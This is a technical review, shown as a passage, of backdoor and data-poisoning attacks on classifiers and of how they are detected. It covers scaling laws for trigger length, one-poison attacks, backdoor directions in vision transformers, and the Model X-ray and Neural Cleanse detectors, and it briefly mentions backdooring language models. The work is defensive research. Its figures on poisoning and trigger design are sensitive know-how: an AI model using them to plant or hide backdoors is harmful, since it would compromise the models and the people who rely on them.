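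The shift of 0.2 could come from poisoned data. Suppose the attacker takes 1% of the training points, all from the class around $-m$, adds $20v$ to each and relabels them $+1$. These points add 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to the average along $v$. (They also shorten the part of $w$ along $m$ by 2%, which the table doesn't include.) With a poisoning rate $\phi$ and a trigger of length $\alpha$, the weight along $v$ is $\phi\alpha$, which raises a triggered point's score by $\phi\alpha^2$. The point reaches the boundary when $\phi\alpha^2 \approx 4$, or $\alpha \approx 2/\sqrt{\phi}$, so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned points needs a trigger ten times as long.

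Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, derive the same power law for a linear classifier fitted by least squares. They then ask what changes if the classifier can learn a feature. Their model is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c,$$

a linear classifier plus one unit that squares the input's component along a direction $u$. The attacker shifts a share $\pi$ of the source class by $\alpha v$ and gives those points the other label. Since $\pi$ counts only the source class, the poisoning rate is $\pi/2$.

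On clean data the best curvature $\beta$ is zero, and the boundary is flat. The poisoned points make $\beta$ grow in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. A triggered input then has a component of about $\alpha$ along $u$, and squaring it contributes another factor of $\alpha^2$. The total push is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, compared with $\pi\alpha^2$ in the linear case. The trigger length needed for a given attack success rate, in the limit of few poisoned points, is

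$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2k}{\pi}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4k}{\pi}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $k$ depends on the required success rate and on how well separated the classes are. For the classes in the worked example and a success rate of 90%, $k \approx 2.69$ and $T = 1$. The table gives the resulting trigger lengths. Its last two columns, calculated from the same formulas, show how far the boundary moves towards the source class when an input's component along the trigger increases from zero to one unit.

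| Poisoned share of source class | Trigger length, linear | Trigger length, learned feature | Boundary shift, linear | Boundary shift, learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.2 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 232 | 18.1 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

The learned feature makes the trigger much shorter but disturbs the boundary near ordinary inputs about as much as the linear backdoor does. In both cases, the disturbance shrinks with the square root of $\pi$. The quadratic backdoor bends the boundary, whereas the linear one tilts it. Squaring also removes the sign, so the classifier would also assign the target class to an input shifted far enough in the direction opposite to the trigger.

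The factor $T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data within a class, is large when the data vary little in the trigger's direction $v$, so triggers in such directions can be shorter. Seddik and Seddik's text mistakenly says the opposite, that triggers can be shorter in directions of large variance.

They also prove that clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, so poisoning a tenth as many points changes accuracy by a hundredth as much. This is the same cancellation as in the worked example. They conclude that a defender has no first-order signature to detect. That is true of overall accuracy, but the boundary and the accuracy on each class both change in proportion to $\pi$. With the classes above and $\pi$ = 1%, the source class loses about 0.13 percentage points of accuracy and the target class gains the same amount, which would again take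 a lot of test data to see.

The scaling laws depend on a favourable choice of $u$, which Seddik and Seddik fix at the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger. When they trained $u$ along with the other parameters, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum response. Their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4, but they drew the training points from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images. In a separate experiment, a neural network needed a shorter trigger when its internal features could change during training than when they were nearly frozen. This result supports the direction of the effect more than the exact exponent.

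Seddik and Seddik connect their result to a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The fourth-root law only partly explains this finding, because if the number of poisoned examples is fixed and the dataset becomes 100 times larger, the trigger must still be about 3.2 times as strong.

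### Stronger triggers can leave smaller marks

Under the averaging rule, a trigger's weight grows without limit as the trigger gets longer. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that a family of error-minimising classifiers, including logistic regression, behaves differently. They also use two Gaussian classes, and they add a penalty on large weights. The attacker adds $\alpha v$ to a fixed share of the training points and relabels them.

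Under their conditions, the learned weights approach those of a classifier trained only on the remaining clean points as $\alpha$ grows. If we add $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ along $v$ to the clean weights, the trigger contributes $\alpha \times 1/\sqrt{\alpha} = \sqrt{\alpha}$ to a poisoned point's score. Raising $\alpha$ from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the added weight from 0.1 to 0.01 but increases the contribution from 10 to 100. The error on the poisoned points therefore vanishes even though the weights hardly differ from the clean ones, so the best classifier must also end up close to the clean one.

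In the worked example, a weight of 0.01 is one standard deviation of the noise. The signal along $v$ was 20 standard deviations because the example assumed a shift of 0.2. A backdoor with a very long trigger might leave a much smaller signal, even for an examiner who knows the direction.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with fewer than half of the points poisoned, and a loss that keeps falling as a correct score rises, as the logistic loss does. It also assumes that the trigger $v$ is unrelated to the difference between the classes, meaning that $v$ is orthogonal to $\mu$, $C\mu$, $C^2\mu$ and so on, where $\mu$ is the class centre and $C$ the covariance. Flynn and colleagues argue that small patches satisfy this approximately, because nobody designs them to resemble a class. When the number of dimensions grows with the number of training points, they prove the weaker result that the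 average weight along the trigger goes to zero.

For the squared loss they give a formula for this weight. With positive constants $A$, $B$ and $D$ that depend on the data and the poisoning rate,

$$\text{weight along } v \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + D\alpha^2}.$$

The weight rises until $\alpha = \sqrt{B/D}$ and falls afterwards. An attacker who trains with a very strong trigger therefore loses effectiveness if they can only show a weak one later, such as a small sticker. The backdoor keeps working if the attacker uses the same strength both times, because the formulas then give the average poisoned point a score that approaches 1, its training label.

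Flynn and colleagues include the noise from a finite training set, which the analysis by Seddik and Seddik does not. Using means and covariances from two CIFAR-10 classes, they calculated how much different parts of the weight vector contribute to the variance of a logistic classifier's score. The class difference contributed 79.9%, sampling noise 19.7%, and the trigger, with a poisoning rate of 5%, less than 0.5%. The worked example in 10,000 dimensions gives similar shares of 79.4%, 19.8% and 0.8%. They also show that the noise term is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of training points, so a theory that assumes plentiful data leaves out the variation that could hide a backdoor.

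They also trained a ResNet-18 on the same two classes, with a 2 × 2 pixel trigger, and averaged over 25 runs. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, and attack success with a fixed test trigger peaked and then fell, as in the linear theory. Success was also highest for triggers along directions in which the images vary little. The experiments measured only accuracy and attack success, so they don't establish that the network's boundary approaches a clean one.

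### A backdoor from one poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, even when the attacker hasn't seen the training data. For linear classifiers, the attacker has to know the training procedure, the number of training examples $n$ and a bound $R$ on the examples' length as vectors. The poisoned example points in a random direction, which in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to all the training data. If it is long enough, it outweighs the other examples' combined contribution along that direction.

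The length that guarantees this is roughly $n\tau R$, where $\tau$ bounds the cosine of the angle between the random direction and any training example. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, $\tau$ has to be about 0.09 for the bound to hold with 95% probability. The guarantee then requires an example about 4,400 times as long as the longest training image. This is a worst-case figure, and Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter examples worked in their experiments on real datasets. They deliberately don't address whether someone checking the data would notice the added example.

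In one special case, the clean data never vary in some direction, for instance because one pixel is black in every image. If the poisoned example lies along that direction, the optimal linear classifier splits into two perpendicular parts, one for the clean data and one for the poisoned example. The backdoored classifier then gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs, and on any blends of them, as a classifier trained without the poisoned example. An examiner therefore can't distinguish the two by testing such images, however many they try.

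The backdoored model's weights still differ from a clean model's. A clean linear model trained with a penalty on large weights puts zero weight on a pixel that is always black, so a nonzero weight there is a clear sign of tampering. In a fully connected network trained without such a penalty, training never updates the first-layer weights attached to that pixel, so they keep their random starting values. Someone who didn't know the seed would find a change to them harder to recognise.

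Peinemann and colleagues extend the one-example attack, but not this exact equivalence, to networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The networks must be very wide, have no constant terms and keep their weights close to their random starting values. The proof that the trigger works uses the fact that multiplying such a network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, or $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for positive $\alpha$. Multiplying the trigger by a large number makes it dominate any ordinary input. Most practical networks have constant terms, which break this property.

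For clean data in general, they prove that the backdoored model's expected error relative to the best possible predictor is at most $n/(n-1)$ times the same measure on the poisoned distribution, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, the factor is 1.00002. This limits the model's error on clean data but does not determine where its boundary lies.

### Relabelled points between the classes

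Points far from the data aren't the only ones with a large influence on the boundary. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, consider relabelled points in the sparse region between two classes. They work with a network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the scores. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of two classes, the region is the strip

$$\left|\left(z - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right| \leq \epsilon.$$

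If we treat the worked example's inputs as features and choose $\epsilon = 0.4$, we get a strip 0.2 wide that contains about 1.1% of the points. Moving the boundary from the middle of the strip to its edge assigns the whole strip to one class and lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, from 97.72% to 97.67%.

Under the proposition, if training includes $k$ relabelled points in such a strip, the share of the strip outside the target class after training is at most of order $e^{-k}$. The error on clean data is of order $\rho$, where $\rho$ bounds how much the poisoned points change the network's parameters. The strip must be narrow compared with the distance between the classes. If the exponential rate held with a constant of 1, five points would leave less than 1% of the strip outside the target class.

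This result is weaker than it looks. The proposition assumes that $\rho$ is small, and much of the argument for an undisturbed clean boundary depends on that assumption. The constants are unspecified and could be large. Taken literally, the second statement also implies that the error on clean data goes to zero as $\rho$ does, which is impossible if the clean network already misclassifies 5% of images. It makes more sense as a bound on the additional error.

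It is still plausible that a few points can move the boundary through a sparse region. If they can, small accidents of training probably can too. In measurements, clean networks do disagree more between images than on them. A shifted boundary in a sparse region is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor by itself. But relabelled points all push predictions towards the target class, while there is no reason for random seeds to favour the same class every time, so an examiner could look for shifts towards the same class in many regions rather than a large shift in one.

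### Orthogonality and linearity in trained networks

In the linear models, the backdoor and the clean task can occupy separate directions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues looked for something similar in deep networks in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, which covers 14 attacks and 12 defences. They noticed that networks learn the backdoor before the clean task. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets-style trigger reached 100% attack success within 10 epochs, when its clean accuracy was still 71%. They therefore treat training as two stages, with parameters $\theta_b$ after learning the backdoor and $\theta_c$ after learning the clean task.

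For small parameter changes, the output on an input $x$ is approximately

$$f(x,\theta_c) \approx f(x,\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how sensitive the output is to each parameter. Orthogonality means that, for triggered inputs, this gradient is at right angles to the change made in the second stage. The last term is then zero, and learning the clean task leaves the backdoor intact. The theorem doesn't cover whether learning the backdoor leaves the outputs on clean inputs unchanged. That would require the gradients on clean inputs to be at right angles to the changes that create the backdoor.

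The angle between clean and backdoor gradients is relevant to both questions. In the BadNets experiment it was 72° after 10 epochs and 79° after 100. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the poisoned data first and then only on clean data, they measured 71° and 73°. They regard about 70° as orthogonal for a deep network, which is generous because the cosine of 70° is 0.34 and that of 79° is 0.19, whereas two random directions in a space with millions of parameters would have a cosine very close to zero. The two tasks interfere less than they could, but these angles don't show that they are completely separate.

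Linearity, their other property, means that the network's response to triggered inputs is close to linear. Their linearity score for the BadNets network was 0.99 at both stages. A strong trigger pushes many ReLUs well into the range where they pass their input unchanged, and a single flat surface can then separate triggered from ordinary inputs. This surface lies among inputs that already receive the target class, so it is not the classifier's decision boundary, and we can infer little from it about the boundary between, say, cats and dogs.

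Both properties also depend on the attack. Zhang and colleagues found them weak for composite attacks, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, and weaker when the backdoor affects only one source class. In these cases the network has to reuse features it needs for the clean task. A linear model with a trigger at right angles to the class difference describes these attacks poorly, and existing defences also tended to do worse against them.

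### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found a closer counterpart of the direction $v$ inside trained networks. They took an image with and without the trigger, recorded the network's internal activations at some layer $l$, and averaged the difference over many images:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^l(x_i^{\text{trig}}) - a^l(x_i)\right).$$

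Here $a^l(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$. A clean network also responds to a patch in the image, so one can calculate such a direction for any network. Finding one therefore doesn't show whether the direction controls the backdoor.

To test this, Karayalçin and colleagues changed the activations of 33 backdoored transformers, which were trained on three datasets and had attack success rates of at least 90%. Adding the direction to the activations for the whole image sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class. Subtracting it in the same way restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images. Changing only the summary token, whose final state determines the label, had much less effect.

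They also removed the direction from the weights. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new weights are

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W,$$

so the layer can no longer write anything along $\hat r$. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, which mixes a faint pattern into the entire image. For every other attack, success fell below 5%.

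These results are good evidence that many backdoors act mainly through one direction that the clean task hardly needs. They don't show that the rest of the boundary matches a clean model's, since accuracy can fall by just 0.8 points even when many individual predictions change. Calculating the direction requires the trigger. An examiner without the trigger faces the same problem as in the worked example with 10,000 dimensions, where the backdoor was obvious along $v$ but not among all possible directions.

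Karayalçin and colleagues tried a test that needs neither the trigger nor any data. It checks whether the weights in the early layers line up unusually well with the direction that the final layer reads out for one class. The test easily detected WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and BPP, which slightly reduces its colour depth, but it failed on attacks with a visible patch. Consistent with this, information about the faint, distributed triggers reached the summary token in earlier layers than information about the fixed patterns did.

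### Where deep networks depart from the models

The theories of Flynn and colleagues and of Seddik and Seddik treat the trigger as a constant vector added to the input. But a pasted square replaces the pixels underneath, so the change it makes depends on the image. A warp moves pixels and has no single input direction. Averaging the activations, as Karayalçin and colleagues did, can still produce a common direction inside the network, but the formulas for $\alpha$ don't apply directly to these triggers.

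Pixel values also have a limited range, so the 3 × 3 square can't have a norm above about 5.2. The boundary returns to its clean position in the limit of an ever stronger trigger, but this square may be far too weak to approach that limit.

Tilting a flat boundary to catch triggered inputs also moves it everywhere along the trigger direction, including near ordinary inputs, which produces the shifts predicted in the table above. This need not happen in a deep network, which can bend its boundary near the triggered inputs and leave it almost unchanged elsewhere. A deep network could also spread the effect more widely than a linear model would. Neither the linear nor the quadratic analysis shows which happens.

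Randomness also affects linear classifiers and deep networks differently. A linear classifier with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights has exactly one best weight vector for a given dataset. If training runs to completion, the starting weights and data order don't affect the result, and only different training data can change it. Deep networks vary from run to run even on the same data. We can't infer from sampling noise in a Gaussian model how large that variation is, or whether it tends to lie along trigger directions.

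All of these theorems also assume that the trainer is honest and only the data is poisoned. Cryptographers have built backdoors that a dishonest trainer could plant, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from a cleanly trained one.

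## Maps of decision regions in clean and backdoored networks

Su and colleagues found that many backdoors change the map of a deep network's decision regions more than retraining with a new random seed does. Their method, Model X-ray, draws planar slices of the input space through ordinary images and measures how much of each slice each label covers. In most of the backdoored models, the labels of the ordinary images cover less area than in clean models, and the backdoor's target class covers more. The method uses only the label that the model returns for each input, so it doesn't require access to the trigger or the weights.

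### Slices that extend far beyond the images

Model X-ray builds its slices the same way as Somepalli and colleagues, but extends them by a factor of 5 in both directions along each axis. It uses 20 slices per model, each through three random images, and queries the model for a label at 100 × 100 points per slice. Examining one model therefore takes 60 images and 200,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, this took 36.5 seconds with one GPU.

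In Somepalli and colleagues' pictures, the triangle of blends between the three images covers up to 35% of the area. If "a factor of 5" means that the picture is five times as wide and as high as the smallest box around the images, the triangle covers at most 2% of it. If the picture instead extends five box lengths beyond the box on every side, the triangle covers at most 0.4%. The supplement to the paper describes the slices as convex combinations of three images, but only the points in the triangle are convex combinations.

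The rest of the picture contains inputs that no camera could produce. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the first image and 0.8 in the second, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. At three times the distance from the first image to the second, the pixel's value is 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.0, twice the value for white. A network can process this number like any other, but an online service that accepts only ordinary image files would have to reduce it to 1. This is a problem because Su and colleagues designed the method for online services.

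### Two scores for a slice

Let $p_m$ be the share of a slice that has the label $m$. The first score is the Rényi entropy of these shares,

$$RE = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\left(\sum_m p_m^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The score is zero when one label covers the whole slice and highest when all labels cover equal areas. Because each label's share of the area is raised to the tenth power, the score depends mainly on the largest share, $p_{\max}$. With natural logarithms, it lies between $\ln(1/p_{\max})$ and $1.11\,\ln(1/p_{\max})$.

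The second score is the share of the slice that the labels of the three images cover. If their labels are $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$ATS = p_a + p_b + p_c,$$

where a label that covers half the slice or more doesn't count. Both scores should be lower for backdoored models.

Here is an invented slice through photographs of a frog, a dog and a ship, once for a clean model and once for a backdoored model with the target class "airplane":

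| Label | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| frog | 20% | 8% |
| dog | 12% | 5% |
| ship | 10% | 7% |
| bird | 35% | 6% |
| cat | 13% | 4% |
| truck | 10% | 0% |
| airplane | 0% | 70% |
| Area score | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Entropy score | 1.17 | 0.40 |

For the clean model, the area score is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.42. The tenth powers of the shares sum to 2.77 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from "bird". The logarithm of this sum is −10.49, and dividing by 1 − 10 = −9 gives an entropy of 1.17. For the backdoored model, the sum is about 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028 and its logarithm is −3.57, so the entropy is 0.40.

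The rule about labels that cover half the slice is for photographs that belong to the target class. If the third photograph showed an airplane instead of a ship and the backdoored areas stayed the same, the three labels would cover 83% of the slice, and the model would look exceptionally clean. Leaving out "airplane" reduces the score to 0.13.

An examiner averages both scores over the 20 slices. If the backdoor has a single target class, the average label shares can also identify that class. In examples from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the target class covered as much as 80% to 90% of the area.

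### AUROCs for seven attacks

Su and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-10 and GTSRB (a collection of German traffic signs), using one architecture per dataset. For each dataset, they trained 20 clean models and 20 per attack, for a total of 640 models. They varied the seed and the target class, and used the same training configuration for clean and backdoored models.

Four of the attacks poison 10% of the training data: BadNets, SSBA (a pattern hidden in the image by steganography), LF (a low-frequency pattern) and BPP. The other three interfere with the model or its training. TrojanNN designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, LIRA learns an invisible trigger by optimization, and Blind changes the loss function. The table shows the AUROC of the area score, then that of the entropy score.

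| Attack | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | GTSRB, MobileNet-V3 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | ImageNet-10, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 / 0.995 | 0.998 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.956 |
| SSBA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.981 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.861 / 0.860 |
| LF | 0.763 / 0.812 | 0.972 / 0.942 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.956 / 0.835 |
| BPP | 0.747 / 0.762 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.900 / 0.832 | 0.976 / 0.913 |
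| TrojanNN | 0.848 / 0.740 | 0.902 / 0.976 | 0.997 / 0.746 | 0.878 / 0.725 |
| LIRA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.988 / 0.979 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Blind | 0.885 / 0.919 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.977 / 0.819 | 0.935 / 0.863 |
| Average | 0.892 / 0.890 | 0.978 / 0.985 | 0.980 / 0.911 | 0.944 / 0.879 |

These numbers compare the backdoor's effect with the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, every BadNets model had a lower area score than every clean model, so none of the seeds gave a clean model a score that low. For BPP, the AUROC was 0.747. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the backdoor changed the score by about as much as a change of seed.

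With 20 models per group, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference between LF and BPP on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the two attacks differ. All seven attacks on a dataset also appear to be compared with the same 20 clean models, so an unusual set of clean models would shift all seven AUROCs for that dataset.

LF, BPP and TrojanNN leave other traces on CIFAR-10. Maximum-margin detection, which needs access to the network itself, had higher AUROCs for these three attacks than both of Model X-ray's scores. On ImageNet-10, however, its average AUROC was only 0.207, because it usually ranked clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

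### Differences that don't come from the trigger

Some of the high AUROCs come from models that classify ordinary images poorly. LIRA models classified only 12.9% of ordinary GTSRB images and 15.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 90.4% and 71.2% for clean models. With accuracy this low, they don't meet the definition of a backdoored model, and their unusual maps may reflect the damage to the classifier. Blind models lost between 8 and 15 percentage points of accuracy on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

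The other five attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 to 2.3 points. If accuracy varied as little between these runs as in Picard's experiment, where the standard deviation was about 0.2 points, accuracy alone would separate even the TrojanNN models from the clean ones almost perfectly. The area score, at 0.848, would do worse. A difference in maps is weaker evidence of a backdoor when the models also differ in accuracy on their ordinary task.

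GTSRB provides better evidence because its SSBA, LF and TrojanNN models were slightly more accurate than clean ones on average, and the area score still had AUROCs of 0.997, 0.972 and 0.902. On ImageNet-10, BadNets, SSBA, TrojanNN and Blind models came within 0.3 points of clean accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.861 to 1.000. In these cases, a general loss of accuracy can't explain the difference in the maps.

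Poisoning also changes how common each label is. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attacker gives the target label to about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The target class started with 5,000, so its share of the training labels roughly doubles. A network might favour a common label for strange inputs even without a trigger.

Su and colleagues tested something close to this by training clean models on versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. The entropy score was 1.081 for the balanced dataset and 0.987 for the most unequal one, and the area score stayed between 0.165 and 0.203. Unequal class sizes seem to have only a small effect, but the models used a training method designed for unequal classes, which may have suppressed it. A more direct control would use the ordinary training method and give one class twice as many genuine images.

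### Thresholds and publicly released models

Su and colleagues chose a threshold for each score by looking at clean and backdoored models with several architectures. They then applied the thresholds to PreActResNet-18 models from an open-source benchmark:

| Dataset | Entropy threshold | Area threshold | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.184 | 87.5% |
| GTSRB | 2.040 | 0.134 | 93.75% |
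| CIFAR-100 | 1.194 | 0.040 | 100% |

This is a harder test than the AUROCs, because the thresholds had to work on models that other people had trained. The paper describes these as results for backdoored models. If the test included no clean models, the accuracies are only true positive rates and don't measure false alarms. The sample was probably small, since 93.75% is exactly 15 out of 16.

The thresholds can't transfer from one dataset to another. On GTSRB, the entropy threshold corresponds to a largest label that covers 13% to 16% of the slice, so a model whose largest label covers 25% would count as backdoored. On CIFAR-10, a model with the same share would look cleaner than average, because the largest label covers 34% to 38% of a typical slice in a clean model. Both ranges follow from the bounds on the entropy score above. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the difference,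 since CIFAR-100 has more classes than GTSRB but a lower entropy threshold.

The area threshold for CIFAR-10 would also flag some clean models as backdoored. In the class-size experiment, clean models trained on balanced data had an average area score of 0.180, just below the threshold of 0.184, so a typical one would be flagged. The two numbers come from different versions of the paper, and details of the models or the score may have changed between them. Even so, the margin is small enough that an examiner should set the threshold using clean models trained with the same recipe as the suspect model.

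### Backdoors that change the map differently or hardly at all

WaNet, the attack that slightly warps the image, raises the area score instead of lowering it. Su and colleagues suggest that the warped training images act like data augmentation and make the network more robust on ordinary images. The map does change, but a test that flags low scores would rank WaNet models as less suspicious than clean ones. Catching both kinds of backdoor would require flagging unusually high scores too, which would cause more false alarms.

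The Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the image, can escape detection. The proposed explanation is that the network has enough spare capacity to learn the pattern without creating a shortcut. In Karayalçin and colleagues' experiment, removing a single direction from the weights disabled the other backdoors but not Blended. A trigger apparently doesn't have to be visible to have a large effect on the map, since SSBA's trigger is invisible and the attack was detected with an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10.

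In another experiment, the attacker chose which classes the trigger affects and where it sends them. These were BadNets models for CIFAR-10, with ten models per strategy:

| Source classes and target classes | Entropy score | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.824 | 0.967 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.829 | 0.862 |
| 3 to 3 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
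| 10 to 10 | 0.423 | 0.746 |

When the trigger sends every class to a different one, no single label should spread over the whole slice. The entropy score tracks the largest label, so it performs no better than chance. The area score still does somewhat better than chance, which suggests that the regions of ordinary images can shrink even when no single class takes over the space. In attacks with one target class, the shrinking and the takeover usually occur together.

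The effect also weakens when the attacker poisons fewer images. Su and colleagues tried rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% on CIFAR-10, and detection improved as the rate rose. They note that some of the attacks also work less well at 1%. Other kinds of detector have the same weakness. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested detectors at a deliberately low poisoning rate and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported at much higher poisoning rates. At a 10% poisoning rate, maximum-margin detection reached between 66% and 98%, depending on the attack.

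Most of the AUROCs for data poisoning therefore come from attacks with fairly high poisoning rates. The earlier example with 150 stamped images has a poisoning rate of 0.3%, less than a third of the lowest rate in this test. A backdoor that works at such a low rate could change the map much less.

### Where the boundary has moved

Label shares can prove that two models disagree. If $p_m$ and $q_m$ are the shares of label $m$ in the same slice for two models, the share of points on which they give different labels is at least

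$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_m |p_m - q_m|.$$

In the invented slice, the differences add up to 140 percentage points, so the models disagree on at least 70% of the points. If the target class covers at least 80% of a real slice in a backdoored model, and no label covers more than 40% of it in a clean model, the two models must disagree on at least 40% of the slice, so some decision boundaries in it have moved.

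Two models can have identical label shares and still disagree at every point, for instance if one labels the left half of a slice "cat" and the right half "dog" and the other does the opposite. Two clean models could also have the same entropy score but disagree over a large area because different labels dominate the distant parts of the slice. Model X-ray's scores don't capture this kind of run-to-run variation, which makes them better at detecting backdoors but a poor measure of how far boundaries move. A direct comparison would apply Somepalli and colleagues' reproducibility score to clean–clean and clean–backdoored pairs on the same slices.

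An average over 20 slices also doesn't show where the boundaries changed. If the target class spreads only over inputs much brighter than white, the area score can fall while the boundaries near photographs stay where they were. Su and colleagues compared extension factors of 3, 5 and 8 and found that for LF, BPP and TrojanNN the anomalies appear over a larger range, so a wider slice improves the entropy score. At least for these attacks, part of the evidence lies far from any natural image. Even in clean CIFAR-10 models, the labels of the three photographs cover only about 18% of a slice, less than the 30% they would cover if all ten labels had equal areas.

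Su and colleagues attribute the large target region to a shortcut into the target class. The maps provide limited support for this explanation, because a slice through three random photographs will usually miss the shortcut's direction. Shortcuts near images and large regions far from them may well have a common cause, but the area of the regions doesn't measure the length of the shortcuts.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Model X-ray, successful or failed, in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work concerns object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) flags backdoored detectors by a change in the distribution of their raw predictions, before duplicate boxes are removed. Its method averaged 96.3% accuracy for two combinations of dataset and architecture.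 This result makes it more plausible that backdoors can shift the overall mix of a model's predictions, but it does not test decision regions.

The models in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) would suit a replication. They include 200 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each of three attacks on CIFAR-10, including WaNet and Blended. Each backdoored model has a clean twin with the same architecture, training settings and seed but different training data. The shared seed probably removes little of the run-to-run variation, but the shared settings ensure that a difference in learning rate, for example, won't be mistaken for the effect of a backdoor. A second clean run for each pair would add the missing measure of run-to-run variation. The poisoning rates range from 5% to 50%, so a replication would still need new models for the low rates at which the effect fades.

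## Distances to the boundary measured by perturbing inputs

Su and colleagues attributed the large target regions they found to shortcuts, which planar slices usually miss. Other researchers look for shortcuts directly by searching for small changes that move ordinary inputs across the boundary. In backdoored models, the change needed to reach one class is often much smaller than the changes needed to reach the others. However, many clean models also have classes that small changes can reach, and few of these studies measured how much shortcuts vary between training runs.

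### The smallest pattern for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), start from the fact that a trigger that works on every class is itself a shortcut, so the smallest pattern that sends all images to the target class can't be larger than the trigger. Let $\delta_c$ be the size of the smallest pattern that sends images from all other classes to class $c$. For a trigger $T$ with target class $t$, the hypothesis is

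$$\delta_t \leq |T| \ll \min_{c \neq t} \delta_c.$$

The second inequality is an empirical claim that classes without a backdoor need much larger patterns.

To find the patterns, the detector gives every pixel a colour $\Delta$ and a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, and changes each image $x$ to

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel completely, and 0 leaves it unchanged. For each class, the search adjusts the colours and the mask until more than 99% of a set of ordinary images receive that class's label, while keeping the sum of the mask values as small as possible. That sum is the size of the pattern, roughly the number of pixels it replaces. Like other distances found by searching, it is an upper bound on the true value, $\delta_c$.

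The detector then checks whether one class has an unusually small pattern. Here are ten invented sizes for a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger is a 4 × 4 square with the target class "airplane":

| Class | Pattern size | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 14 | 54 | 4.55 |
| automobile | 72 | 4 | 0.34 |
| bird | 59 | 9 | 0.76 |
| cat | 66 | 2 | 0.17 |
| deer | 62 | 6 | 0.51 |
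| dog | 56 | 12 | 1.01 |
| frog | 70 | 2 | 0.17 |
| horse | 75 | 7 | 0.59 |
| ship | 80 | 12 | 1.01 |
| truck | 92 | 24 | 2.02 |

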